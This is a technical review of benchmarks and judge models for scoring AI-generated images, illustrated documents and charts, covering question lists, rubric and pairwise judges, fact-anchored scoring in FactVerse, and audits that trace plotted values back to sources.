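KnowVis has two main types of question. *Required* questions cover the minimum that must be right, such as whether the rays bend towards a single point. *Optional* questions cover correct additions, such as a label on the focal point, and measure how much knowledge the picture conveys. The judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, receives the prompt, the image, the questions, background knowledge and criteria for judging the answers. One part of the benchmark has 1,622 cases that each test a narrow piece of knowledge, and an image passes only if it satisfies every required question.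 The other part has 550 open-ended cases, with separate percentage scores for the required and optional questions.

On 480 images from the narrow cases, the judge agreed with human labels on 94.51% of questions. It was right about the image as a whole less often, 88.12% of the time, because one wrong answer can change the overall result. In detecting details that people marked as wrong, the judge had a precision of 92.07% and a recall of 80.22%, so it was usually right when it marked a detail as wrong, but it missed about one wrong detail in five. Its accuracy looks high partly because most details were right. The published figures imply that a judge that marked every detail as right would have scored about 79%.

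Even a recall of 80% may be an overestimate. Half of the 480 images came from cases that the researchers had used to refine the judge's instructions. When they reran the same model with the same settings, recall fell to 74.44% and precision to 83.63%. With GPT 5.5 as the judge, recall was 69.11%. Still, none of the ten image models moved more than two places in the ranking. The judge is therefore more dependable for comparing image models than for approving a single picture.

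Google's Nano Banana 2 ranked first on the narrow cases and scored highest on knowledge in a sample of 100 open-ended cases. Midjourney V7 and Kling Image 3.0 Omni were among the weaker models on the narrow cases, although people rated Midjourney's images highly for their looks. The models generally drew the right objects more reliably than they drew relations, labels, arrows and formulas. For example, a diagram could show a lens correctly but get its light rays wrong.

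Yu and colleagues also rewrote 240 prompts to state the missing facts as direct visual instructions. The share of images that passed rose from 27.1% to 40.8%. Some failures therefore came from facts the image model didn't know or didn't apply, although the rewriting also changed the prompts in other ways. Most images still failed with the facts in the prompt.

### Showing the judge where to look

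Some questions are too hard for a VQA model to answer in one step. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, published a benchmark of 801 difficult prompts in October 2026. One asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. The benchmark starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice, and gives the image zero if any of these fails. For the dice, the hard part then works like this:

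1. A vision-language model finds each die and draws a box around it.
2. The model checks whether the boxes are in the right places and tries again if they aren't.
3. The boxes and the number on each die go into a file.
4. A short program counts the dice and adds up the numbers.

The researchers call the boxes and lines *grounding*, which here means marking things in the image, not checking whether a source supports them. They tested it on 117 questions that needed such evidence. The model agreed with the majority of three people on 91.5% of the questions with grounding, compared with 68.4% without it. Since grounding meant the model no longer had to count or add, the improvement suggests that it can often recognize the parts of an image correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. An equivalent for bar charts would be a line from the top of each bar to the axis.

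Grounding takes an average of 59.5 model calls per image. It sometimes fails, for example when objects are tiny or overlap, and the benchmark then leaves the task out of the score. Grounding failed more often with weaker image generators, so the generators' scores don't all cover the same tasks. If the omitted images are worse than average, the weaker generators' scores are too high.

The best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, satisfied every hard question on 23.9% of its scored tasks. GPT-Image-2.5 did so on 14.9%, which rose to 33.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw the pictures, reached 40.5%, but its pictures scored lower on aesthetics than GPT-Image-2.5's. These scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests, because the researchers chose the prompts for their difficulty.

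*LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) replaces the questions with formal logic. A detector lists the objects in an image with their properties and positions, and a logic solver checks the list against the prompt's requirements. The best generator in the study satisfied 84% of prompts with one requirement but only 20% of those with several. So far the method covers only simple scenes of coloured shapes.

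### Are question lists better than similarity scores?

Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, doubted that question lists were worth the resources they take. They argued that researchers had tested their own new metrics on images that were easy to tell apart, using subjective human ratings. Their test, T2IScoreScore, has 165 prompts, each with a set of images that contain more and more errors. For a prompt about a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, one image is correct, the next has no fruit, and another has no fruit and a blue shirt. A good metric should score each image lower than the one before.

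CLIPScore's average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.71. DSG's ranged from 0.70 to 0.80 depending on the VQA model, excluding one very weak model. On real mistakes by image generators, the correlation was 0.69 for CLIPScore and between 0.54 and 0.73 for DSG. The researchers roughly estimated that the best version of DSG needed about a million times as much computation as CLIPScore.

On a second measure, of how clearly a metric separates images with different errors, CLIPScore scored 0.91 and question lists at most 0.85. But a metric gets a full score on this measure even if it rates the worse images higher. The groups also average only about three images each, so CLIPScore, which almost never gives two images the same score, can separate them by chance, while question lists often produce ties. The ordering test is biased against CLIPScore, because it penalizes slightly different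 scores for images with the same number of errors. The ordering test is still the better evidence, and it shows a small advantage for question lists that depends on a good VQA model.

Later studies answer part of this criticism. For GenEval 2, people checked each atom separately instead of giving an overall rating, and half of the generators were recent. Better VQA models have also widened the gap between question lists and CLIPScore. In tests by Chen and colleagues, question lists with Qwen3-VL-32B correlated at 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.28 for CLIPScore, though Saxon and colleagues distrust ratings of this kind. In KnowVis, CLIPScore's correlation with human labels was between −0.12 and 0.22 across three fields of knowledge, while the judge's was at least 0.88. That comparison favours the judge because it answered the same questions as the people.

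None of these comparisons repeats the original test. The main comparison in GenEval 2 omits CLIPScore and pools images from different prompts. The evidence for using question lists is therefore strong for complex prompts and unstated facts, but weaker for ranking several nearly identical versions of one picture.

### Errors that no question catches

A list of questions can miss part of the text. If the questions for the power-mix paragraph covered only whether the chart showed wind and gas in 2025, the statistics-office chart would pass, even though it shows gas ahead of wind. GenEval 2 avoids such gaps because its prompts and questions both come from templates, but people don't write reports from templates. For ordinary text, another model can compare the questions with the original. Cho and colleagues used GPT-3.5 this way and found that DSG's questions covered 96% of the facts in 160 prompts.

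Invented details, such as the values in the monthly chart, are harder to catch because questions drawn from the text don't cover what the text leaves out.

Two recent methods use questions about content beyond the prompt. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on training image models, applies four fixed questions to every image to detect visual styles that nobody requested. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model that lists the objects and relations in the image, using the prompt as context, and then writes questions about them. These questions can therefore cover an object that nobody requested. But they are about realism and distortion, so a neatly drawn chart bar with an invented value would probably pass.

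The VQA model can also answer wrongly, so researchers often check it by putting the same questions to a second model. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* does this for its Soft-TIFA scores. In the GenOlympiad study by Hu and colleagues, any two of the three judge models gave the same answer at least 96.7% of the time. But models can miss the same errors. In KnowVis, the rerun and both alternative judges each missed at least a quarter of the wrong details.

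Agreement between judges doesn't help when the text itself is wrong. The solver in LogicVal can detect a text that contradicts itself before an image is generated, which image models do badly. When told to draw an empty scene if the requirements conflicted, the best model did so for only 23% of the contradictory prompts. But a consistent text can still be false, and an image that reproduces its mistake will pass every question. To catch the mistake, the expected answers must come from another source, such as a first-aid manual or, in the FactVerse benchmark, facts fixed in advance.

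## Scoring whole documents that mix text and images

Every picture in a repair manual can pass its own list of questions while the manual as a whole is still wrong. Take a guide to changing a car wheel in four steps: loosen the nuts, raise the car, swap the wheel and tighten the nuts. Each step should have one picture. Even if each picture is accurate in itself, the guide can fail in several ways:

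- The picture of the jack is beside the instruction to tighten the nuts.
- The steps and their pictures are both in the wrong order, so they match each other, but the reader raises the car too early.
- The car is red in step 1 and blue in step 2.
- Steps 1 and 4 have the same picture of a wrench on a nut.
- The user asked for four pictures and got three, or got one picture divided into four panels.

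In *Wan-Weaver*, Xing, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report the last of these faults in their own unified model of the same name. When they asked it for a sushi guide with exactly four images, it drew a single grid.

Two of these requirements can conflict. Four copies of one picture would show a perfectly consistent car. Xing and colleagues suspect that a rival model, Google's Nano Banana, got its high consistency scores partly by producing repeated or nearly identical images.

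Yu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *IntReal*, a benchmark from October 2026, therefore measure repetition separately. A vision model turns each image into a vector, and the score depends on $s$, the highest cosine between any two neighbouring images:

$$\text{diversity} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \le 0.85 \\ \dfrac{1-s}{0.15} & \text{if } s > 0.85 \end{cases}$$

A cosine of 0.97 gives a diversity of 0.2. Because the formula compares only neighbours, it would miss the repeated wrench in steps 1 and 4. It might also penalize two charts that share a layout but show different years.

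### Four ways to score a document

In the most common design, a judge model marks the document against written criteria, called a *rubric*. InterleavedBench, WeaverBench and the SynJudge model work this way. OpenING instead has a judge choose the better of two documents. *Interleaved Scene Graphs for Interleaved Text-and-Image Generation Assessment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ISG-Bench, which uses questions based on a graph of the document's parts. IntReal compares generated documents with real ones.

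| Benchmark or judge | Input | Output | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterleavedBench | Request and finished document | Five scores from 0 to 5 | Errors that look plausible to the judge |
| WeaverBench | Request and finished document | Five scores from 0 to 10, plus a separate image count | A wrong number of images, if one reads only the overall score |
| SynJudge | Question and illustrated answer | Four scores from 0 to 5 | An invented visual that complements the text |
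| OpenING | Two documents for the same request | A winner or a tie | Faults that both documents share |
| ISG-Bench | Document and a graph of its text and image blocks | Answers at four levels | Anything that no question covers |
| IntReal | Generated document and a real one on the same subject | Seven scores from 0 to 100 | False details that fit the rest of the document |

### Marking against a rubric

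*Holistic Evaluation for Interleaved Text-and-Image Generation* (2024) introduced InterleavedBench, a benchmark of 815 requests. GPT-4o scores each output for text quality, visual quality, consistency between images, coherence between text and images, and helpfulness. In the paper's results, which are now out of date, the best composite system, GPT-4o with DALL-E 3, averaged 4.13 out of 5, while the integrated models that wrote their own text reached at most 1.84.

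The comparison with human ratings is less dated. The judge's rank correlation with people was 0.72 for text quality, but only 0.43 for consistency between images and 0.40 for coherence between text and images. The judge was therefore much weaker on the relations that matter most in a mixed document, although it still did better than CLIPScore, whose correlation for text-image coherence was only 0.20. The judge also gave the two composite systems clearly different coherence scores (4.55 and 4.13 out of 5), while people rated them almost the same (2.31 and 2.27 out of 3).

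WeaverBench, which Xing and colleagues built to test Wan-Weaver, has 512 everyday requests, half of which include images. A GPT-based judge scores how well the output follows the request, how well the text and images are sequenced, whether the text and images agree, whether the images are consistent with each other, and whether anything is missing. To make the scores less arbitrary, the judge's instructions describe each whole-number score from 0 to 10.

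Some of the requests specify a number of images, and a separate measure records how often the system produces exactly that number:

| System | Overall score | Completeness | Correct number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-Weaver | 8.43 | 8.46 | 93.4% |
| Nano Banana | 8.38 | 8.29 | 66.4% |
| Emu3.5 | 7.53 | 7.41 | 48.4% |

The top two systems look equally good overall, but Nano Banana got the count wrong in a third of these cases. Even the completeness score hardly reflects this. For a wheel-changing guide, it would be better to treat the count as a separate requirement.

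For *A High-Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation*, ten experts scored illustrated answers on four criteria: text completeness, image completeness, image quality, and synergy, which rewards text and images that complement each other. The researchers then trained a judge model, SynJudge, to score answers on the same criteria, using 38,400 of the expert-scored answers for training and another 9,600 for testing.

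SynJudge's scores were within one point of the human score 95.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4o without this training. One point is a generous tolerance on a scale from 0 to 5, because a judge that always gave a 4 would agree with every human 3, 4 and 5. The root-mean-square error is more informative because it gives large misses extra weight. For synergy, it was 0.67 points for SynJudge and 1.18 for GPT-4o, so the training helped.

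A low synergy score can have several causes. The unified model BAGEL scored 4.23 for image quality but 2.87 for synergy, so its images looked good but often added little to the answer. D-DiT scored 3.67 for image completeness but 0.26 for synergy, probably because its text was nearly useless (0.28 for completeness). GPT-4o with DALL-E 3 had the highest synergy score of the 13 existing systems, at 3.87.

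A high synergy score doesn't mean that a visual has evidence support, and the invented monthly chart might do very well.

All three rubrics leave open what a system should do when the user doesn't say how many pictures to make. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *UniWeaver*, published a benchmark for this in November 2026. Its 120 requests state only a goal, and the system has to decide how to divide the subject and what to illustrate. A program first checks that each passage has exactly one image. Three judge models then mark the output against a hidden checklist, and the quality score is

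$$Q = 0.45\,T + 0.35\,V + 0.10\,W + 0.10\,A$$

where $T$ is how much of the required content the text covers, $V$ is how much of it the images cover, $W$ is writing quality and $A$ is the alignment of images with text. A document could therefore have no alignment at all and still score 0.90, if it met the other criteria in full. The penalty for invalid outputs is also mild. The average quality of the valid outputs for each type of task is multiplied by the square root of their share, so a system that fails the format check half the time loses 29% of its score.

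Chen and colleagues also tested a procedure that plans each passage and image first, then redraws images that fail a visual check. It raised BAGEL's total from 27.7 to 58.9 out of 100 without retraining the model. Alignment has so little weight in the total that readers can't tell from it how much of the gain came from a better match between text and images.

### Choosing between two documents

OpenING, from 2025, avoids having to define what a 7 means. Two systems respond to the same request and a judge picks the better document. The judge can be GPT-4o or IntJudge, a model trained for these comparisons. Xing and colleagues reran the benchmark with newer systems and reported Wan-Weaver's win rate in four ways:

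| Treatment of ties | GPT-4o as judge | IntJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge has to lean one way | 91.8% | 62.9% |
| Ties dropped | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| A tie counts as half a win | 91.9% | 55.3% |
| A tie counts as no win | 91.3% | 11.5% |

The last three rows imply that IntJudge called about 88% of the comparisons ties, while GPT-4o called about 1% ties. IntJudge's 92.9% is therefore based on roughly one comparison in eight, though a reader who saw only that row would think the judges agreed almost perfectly.

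Which system ranks first also depends on the judge. When the judges had to favor one output over the other, GPT-4o ranked Wan-Weaver slightly ahead of Nano Banana (91.8% and 91.0%). IntJudge ranked Nano Banana first with 67.6%, and Wan-Weaver came third, just behind GPT-4o with DALL-E 3. A GPT-based judge that scored documents individually on OpenING's seven criteria also scored Nano Banana higher, at 8.85 out of 10 to Wan-Weaver's 8.67. The two systems are probably too close for this benchmark to separate. Both are well ahead of older unified models such as Emu3, which scored 5.76.

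Win rates also depend on the competing documents. A system can win 90% of its comparisons because the other documents are poor, so an editor can't tell from the win rate whether the winning document is fit to publish.

### Questions at four levels

ISG-Bench extends question lists from single images to documents. It represents the response as a *scene graph*, which records how the blocks of text and the images relate to one another. For a recipe for egg fried rice, the questions at its four levels might be:

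1. Whole response: does it explain how to make the dish?
2. Structure: does each step have its text first and its picture second?
3. Blocks: does the second picture show what the second step describes?
4. Single image: is the egg in the pan?

This helps locate a fault. For example, if the second and third pictures are swapped, they can pass at the fourth level but fail at the third.

The benchmark has 1,150 examples with reference answers. Composite systems scored 111% higher than unified models on whole responses, but they still did poorly on blocks and single images. A good overall impression can therefore hide local errors, which is a reason to be careful with the single scores that rubrics produce.

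Later researchers have criticized both ISG-Bench and OpenING. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) notes that they include specialized tasks, such as transforming 3D scenes, that most models can't process. It proposes a set of 150 more ordinary requests instead. *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (2026) replaces ISG-Bench's scoring with four measures, one of which covers consistency across a sequence of images. In *IntReal*, Yu and colleagues object that ISG-Bench's levels describe parts of a document and not distinct abilities. A model could fail at the block level because it can't plan, can't draw or can't remember what it drew earlier. (They also mention UniM, a 2026 benchmark that goes further and tests arbitrary combinations of media as input and output.)

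### Comparing with real documents

IntReal uses human-made documents as its standard. Its 600 test items come from travel guides, Wikipedia, a cooking site and three animated series, each with three to ten images. In the first test, a system generates a complete document with the same number of images as the original. In the second, it receives the beginning of the real document and generates only the next image. The second test compares image generation more fairly because no system has to build on its own earlier mistakes.

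The table shows how the seven measures work and gives scores for three models. The SenseNova-U1 column is for an 8-billion-parameter version that Yu and colleagues trained further. This version had the highest average score of the open models.

| Measure | What it records | Nano Banana 2 | SenseNova-U1 | Emu3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text richness | Share of texts that a judge found at least as informative as the real one | 90.8 | 27.8 | 14.0 |
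| Text logicality | Share of texts that a judge found coherent and plausible | 97.5 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Image aesthetics | Rating from an image-quality model | 82.3 | 78.5 | 81.2 |
| Image diversity | Absence of near-copies among neighbouring images | 83.6 | 93.3 | 75.5 |
| Number of images | Share of documents with exactly the right number | 95.3 | 93.8 | 39.7 |
| Context fidelity | How well the next image meets requirements drawn from what precedes it | 76.7 | 85.6 | 65.6 |
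| Subject consistency | Similarity of the next image to the real one | 67.7 | 67.1 | 61.5 |
| Average | | 84.8 | 73.8 | 59.0 |

Nano Banana 2 leads SenseNova-U1 by 11 points on average, but the lead comes entirely from its text. On the other five measures, SenseNova-U1 averages 83.7 and Nano Banana 2 averages 81.1. SenseNova-U1's extra training used rewards similar to some of these measures, which might have helped, but the model averaged 82.8 even before that training. The overall ranking would mislead someone who already has the text and needs pictures.

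Context fidelity needs some care too. A vision-language model writes at least two requirements for each image from the preceding text and images, and then checks how many the new image meets. If it meets $K$ of $R$ requirements, its score is

$$\text{fidelity} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } K = 0 \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{K-1}{R-1} & \text{if } K \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

An image that meets one requirement out of five gets 0.5, and one that meets three gets 0.75. A score of 76.7 therefore doesn't mean that images met 77% of their requirements. The requirements can also be wrong, because the researchers kept a document even if its real images met only half of them.

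Subject consistency compares the generated picture with the one in the original document, so a correct picture of the same dish from another angle could lose points. For this reason, the measure covers only tutorials and stories, where the same subjects recur.

In 750 paired comparisons across five of the measures, the automatic scores agreed with experts 83.3% of the time. The five models tested ranged from very weak to very strong, at least in their text, so some comparisons were probably easy. The measures correlate only weakly with one another (below 0.42), which suggests that they capture different things but doesn't show that each one is accurate.

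The real document isn't a source for the facts in the generated one. The judge of text logicality relies on the request and common knowledge, so a travel guide with a plausible but wrong bus fare could pass.

### FactVerse and documents with known facts

The FactVerse benchmark, which Shan and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, compares documents with facts that experts have verified. It has 3,000 items, 2,000 in English and 1,000 in Chinese, divided equally among four tasks:

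- describing a person, place or thing
- explaining how a system works
- giving step-by-step instructions
- analysing data and drawing a chart.

Twelve master's and doctoral students in science and engineering collected the material from sources such as Wikipedia, wikiHow and the OECD. At least two of them assessed each item independently. If they disagreed and a senior expert couldn't resolve the ambiguity, the team discarded the item. Each request specifies the number of images.

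The scoring combines a trained judge, questions and simple rules. FactJudge, the judge, is the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B after training on 8,000 scored examples. In 40% of these examples, the errors were severe, such as reversed causes or steps in the wrong order. FactJudge must write out its reasoning before giving a score. The *anchored questions* are like those for single images, but their expected answers come from the verified facts rather than the request. The rules cover things a program can count, such as images and key terms.

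These produce five scores from 0 to 100, and the overall score is their plain average:

| Score | How it is calculated |
|---|---|
| Image facts | FactJudge's rating of the images |
| Text facts | Half FactJudge's rating of the text, half the share of key terms that appear in it |
| Anchored questions | Share with the expected answer |
| Image-text synergy | Half FactJudge's rating, half the CLIP cosine times 100 |
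| Compliance | Share of format rules that the output follows |

A perfect document would get a synergy score of about 70, because CLIP cosines rarely exceed 0.4 even for good matches. A score of 60 is therefore much better than it would be if documents could reach 100.

#### The first-aid example

Shan and colleagues illustrate the method with instructions for helping a choking person, in which the images show the rescuer's fists on the victim's breastbone. A judge using criteria like InterleavedBench's gave full marks for image quality, text quality, consistency between images and helpfulness, and 4 out of 5 for text-image coherence. It gave an overall score of 9.5 out of 10 and praised the images for showing the correct posture.

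FactVerse gave the same output 3 for image facts, 0 for anchored questions, 4 for text facts, 6 for synergy and 10 for compliance, all out of 10:

$$\frac{3+0+4+6+10}{5} = 4.6$$

The output failed both anchored questions. It didn't tell the rescuer to check whether the victim could cough or speak, and the hands weren't below the ribs.

The score of 4.6 is much more accurate than 9.5, but it is still generous. The output earned 10 for compliance because it followed the requested format, even though the format doesn't help the victim. Without the compliance score, the average would be 3.25. FactVerse also has a safety rule that reduces the image-fact score to the minimum if the instructions are medically contraindicated. The example doesn't apply this rule, and even if it did, the overall score would only fall to 4.0, whereas the all-must-pass rule would reject the document.

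#### Results by kind of system

Shan and colleagues tested ten systems. The five unified models were Anole, Emu3, VILA-U, Show-o and VARGPT, all from 2024 or early 2025. The three composite systems were GPT-4o (an August 2024 version) with DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.5 with FLUX, and Qwen3-VL-30B with Stable Diffusion 3. The two tool-using agents were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 with web search and code, both from 2025. The results therefore apply to systems at least a generation old.

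| System | Image facts | Text facts | Anchored questions | Synergy | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified models (range) | 17.4–24.3 | 52.5–60.6 | 21.1–25.1 | 30.8–39.7 | 76.5–85.7 | 40.6–45.6 |
| Composite systems (range) | 24.4–27.2 | 75.2–81.1 | 30.2–35.6 | 45.5–48.4 | 95.4–97.5 | 54.1–57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 agent | 45.2 | 87.4 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 90.3 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5 agent | 47.5 | 86.5 | 55.7 | 60.7 | 87.4 | 67.6 |

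(The averages for the unified models are recalculated here, because the published ones are about a point below the mean of their parts. The paper's prose also credits Gemini 2.5 with the 47.5 and 55.7 that its results table gives to GPT-5.)

Composite systems wrote much more accurate text than unified models, but their images were only slightly more accurate. Evidently, being able to state a fact correctly in text was not enough to depict it correctly. Including compliance in the overall average also makes the agents' advantage look smaller. GPT-5 leads GPT-4o with DALL-E 3 by about 10 points when compliance is included and about 15 when it is excluded.

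The agents' lead in image facts depends heavily on the task:

| Task | Best agent | Best composite system | Best unified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, places and things | 48.0 | 36.0 | 31.0 |
| How a system works | 28.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 34.0 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| Data analysis | 80.0 | 20.0 | 14.0 |

In the data analysis task, the agents could write code that plots the numbers, while the other systems had to draw the bars as pictures. Without this task, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o with DALL-E 3 falls from about 20 points to 7. Shan and colleagues write that code eliminates invented numbers, but GPT-5 still failed 23% of the anchored questions in this task. The task is also easier than writing a report, because the request comes with the data.

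For step-by-step instructions, the researchers credit the agents with better planning. The image-fact scores don't support this, since Emu3 did as well as GPT-5. The scores on the anchored questions support it somewhat better, with GPT-5 at 48.0% and the best composite system at 40.4%.

#### Agreement with experts

The researchers tested the scoring by comparing it with expert judgements using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.78 for FactVerse and 0.61 for GPT-4o as a holistic judge. If there are no ties, FactVerse put 89% of pairs in the same order as the experts, and GPT-4o about 80%. The Spearman correlations were 0.85 for FactVerse and 0.67 for GPT-4o.

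An ablation, which removes or replaces one component at a time, shows where the gain came from:

| Version of the scoring | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o instead of FactJudge | 0.70 |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B instead of FactJudge | 0.64 |
| No anchored questions | 0.67 |
| No rules | 0.72 |
| No judge model at all | 0.42 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation was 0.61 for a holistic score and 0.70 inside FactVerse. About half of the improvement therefore came from the verified facts, questions and rules, and half from training the judge. In a separate test, removing only the check on the number of images lowered the correlation by just 0.03. This fits the first-aid example, where perfect compliance was a poor indicator of quality.

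The evidence that FactJudge can catch new kinds of errors is weaker. On 50 altered science questions with images, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4o (a difference of three questions) and 58% for the untrained model. Its training examples also included outputs from Anole, Show-o and Emu3, so it had already been trained on typical mistakes from three of the systems it scored.

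#### Four kinds of failure

Shan and colleagues describe four recurring failures, and they don't all need the same test.

The first is a picture that lacks a feature mentioned in the text. One system correctly wrote that fiddler crabs have claws of very different sizes, but drew a symmetrical crab. A question based on the text would reveal this error.

In the second, the system draws something generic instead of the required structure. When asked for an annotated diagram of a desalination plant, a system drew an ordinary exterior view of one. The verified answer describes an intake pipe buried 15 metres under the seabed, which an exterior view can't show. A judge without that answer might accept the picture because it looks like a desalination plant.

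The third failure is drift. In instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the person's appearance changed from one step to the next. Each image could be acceptable alone, so only comparing the images would reveal the problem.

The fourth combines misreading and misdrawing. A system had to calculate the average age at which people leave the labour market, then compare three countries where they leave early with three where they leave late. The average was 62, but the output labelled "early" countries such as France and Belgium with an average of 68. The checker needs the original data to catch this kind of error, because the chart and text could agree on the same wrong number.

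FactVerse can detect the second and fourth failures because experts prepared the answers in advance. A newly written market report has no prepared answers, so a checker must first find the source of each number.

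## Auditing charts and figures in reports against their sources

In October 2026, Yue and colleagues published an audit that tries to trace every value in a finished chart back to a source. They used it to compare seven systems, including their own, Frame-Evidence Co-Adaptation (FECA), which changes its plan for a chart if the evidence it finds doesn't fit.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, notes that figure generators tend to check whether a chart is readable and plausible, but don't recompute the plotted values from the data. The invented monthly chart of wind power would pass such a check.

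### Checking one value at a time

The audit tests each plotted value in three steps:

1. GPT-5.4 reads the numbers from the image of the chart.
2. It compares each number with the source that came with the chart. The source has to contain a number for the same measure, unit, entity and period, and the plotted number may differ from it by at most 10%.
3. If that source doesn't settle the matter, the auditor searches the web for a number that matches in the same four respects, again with a margin of 10%.

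Suppose a report has a chart of wind's share of electricity in six countries in 2020 and 2025, and cites a report by an energy agency as its source. The chart has 12 values, and each gets one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | What the auditor found | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Given-source correct | The agency's report has a matching number | 5 |
| Given-source error | The agency's report has a different number | 0 |
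| Open-search correct | Another source has a matching number | 2 |
| Open-search error | Another source has a different number | 1 |
| Not found | No source has a number for that country and year | 4 |

The verified-correct rate is the share of values that either source check confirms:

$$\frac{5+2}{12} \approx 58\%$$

The chart as a whole fails, because Yue and colleagues call a chart faithful only if its own source confirms every value. Even the two values confirmed elsewhere count against it. They are probably right, but a reader who follows the citation won't find them.

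A value marked "not found" may still be correct, because the four missing numbers could be in a database that the search tool can't open or on a page that it missed. The share of correct values is between 58% (7 of 12), if all four are wrong, and 92% (11 of 12), if all four are right. The audit can't narrow this range, so it measures how much of a chart someone can verify, which may be less than how much of it is true.

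### Real numbers in the wrong place

Unsupported numbers are often real values taken from the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported claims used a value that existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. The sample is small and the claims were not specifically about charts, but a chart can also present real values as something they are not, as the statistics-office chart would under a misleading title.

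Long sources make a wrong number easier to miss, because they contain so many numbers that some will match it by chance. The study's checker therefore scores whether the words around a claim identify the right result. It also compares each claim with decoys, which are nearby numbers that could be mistaken for the right one.

The 10% margin is a weaker part of the audit by Yue and colleagues. Some margin is reasonable, since sources round their figures and unlabelled bars are hard to read exactly. But if a country's wind share rose from 10.0% to 10.5% and a chart showed it falling to 9.5%, the audit would still confirm both values, because 9.5 is within 10% of 10.5. For charts whose main point is a small change or a close ranking, an auditor should also check the direction of the change or the order of the bars.

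*MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, November 2026) can use a much smaller margin because it gives each system the data. In each of its 386 tasks, a system writes an illustrated report from one or more tables. A model then extracts the plotted values from the charts, and database queries compute the correct values. A chart fails if more than 5% of its points are off by more than 1%, or by more than two percentage points for proportions. A chart with 12 values therefore fails if one is wrong, while a line with 100 points can have five wrong and still pass.

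This also removes the "not found" outcome, because every correct value follows from the tables, but it means the benchmark doesn't test whether a system can find good data. Lin and Tang report that "numerical hallucination" affected 38.5% of reports even though the systems had the data.

One benchmark scores a chart's fidelity to the data separately from its consistency with the text. When a single judge assessed text and charts together, scores were 8–12 points higher than with two specialized judges. The benchmark's paper interprets this as good work in one medium hiding errors in the other. An editor who reads a fluent paragraph and then glances at the chart below it could miss errors in the same way.

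### Seven systems compared

Yue and colleagues had each system write reports on 100 topics that experts at organizations such as Pew Research and Our World in Data had covered. They audited the charts and also had a judge model rate *figure-text consistency*, or how well each chart connects to and supports the surrounding discussion, from 1 to 5. In the table, "contradicted" combines the errors from both stages of the audit.

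| System | Figure-text consistency | Verified correct | Contradicted | Not found | Values per chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4.42 | 63.2% | 15.4% | 21.5% | 4.2 |
| FECA | 4.37 | 86.1% | 1.6% | 12.3% | 21.1 |
| TVIR-Agent | 4.31 | 37.4% | 17.8% | 44.8% | 6.1 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 4.21 | 58.6% | 10.2% | 31.2% | 4.0 |
| CogGen | 3.45 | 9.3% | 9.6% | 81.0% | 18.8 |
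| EvoScientist | 2.77 | 29.2% | 21.2% | 49.6% | 14.3 |
| Multimodal DeepResearcher | 2.77 | 9.7% | 13.5% | 76.8% | 13.8 |

The top four systems score almost the same on figure-text consistency, from 4.21 to 4.42, but their verified-correct rates range from 37% to 86%. The consistency scores alone would show no important difference between FECA and TVIR-Agent, although the auditor could confirm fewer than two in five of TVIR-Agent's values.

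The two measures are related, though. The three systems with the lowest consistency scores also have the three lowest verified-correct rates, and the rank correlation across all seven systems is about 0.81. A low consistency score is therefore a useful warning, but a high one is much less informative.

#### A relevant source is not enough

TVIR-Agent attached a source to every chart, and the auditor judged 98% of those sources accessible and relevant. But the sources confirmed only 32% of the plotted values and contradicted another 11%. The sources attached by OpenAI's system confirmed 61% of its plotted values. So a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the numbers came from that page.

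For CogGen, the more basic problem was that only 26% of its charts had a source at all. This is surprising, because CogGen checks plotted values against the evidence it has collected. TVIR-Agent also checks data before it draws a chart. These checks don't guarantee that the values in the finished chart will pass an outside audit.

#### How much depends on the missing values

The ranking changes somewhat depending on how one counts the values that the auditor couldn't find. If all of them were correct, OpenAI's system would reach 85%, just below the 86% that the auditor confirmed for FECA, but Perplexity's would reach 90%. Perplexity also moves ahead of OpenAI if the missing values are left out, with 85% of the remaining values correct compared with 80%. OpenAI leads Perplexity in the table because the auditor could trace more of its values, not because sources contradicted fewer of them.

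Ranking the systems by the share of charts whose values are all confirmed might change the order too. FECA plots about 21 values per chart and OpenAI's system only about four, so each FECA chart has many more chances to fail. The attached sources confirmed 82.7% of FECA's values. If the unconfirmed values were scattered at random, a 21-value FECA chart would pass only about 2% of the time, while a four-value chart by OpenAI's system would pass about 14% of the time, despite the system's lower rate per value. The unconfirmed values probably cluster in certain charts, so more charts would pass than these estimates suggest. Because the published results give the share of values confirmed and not the share of faithful charts, they are a better guide to how carefully a system handles data than to how many of its charts an editor could print unchanged.

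#### Is the comparison fair?

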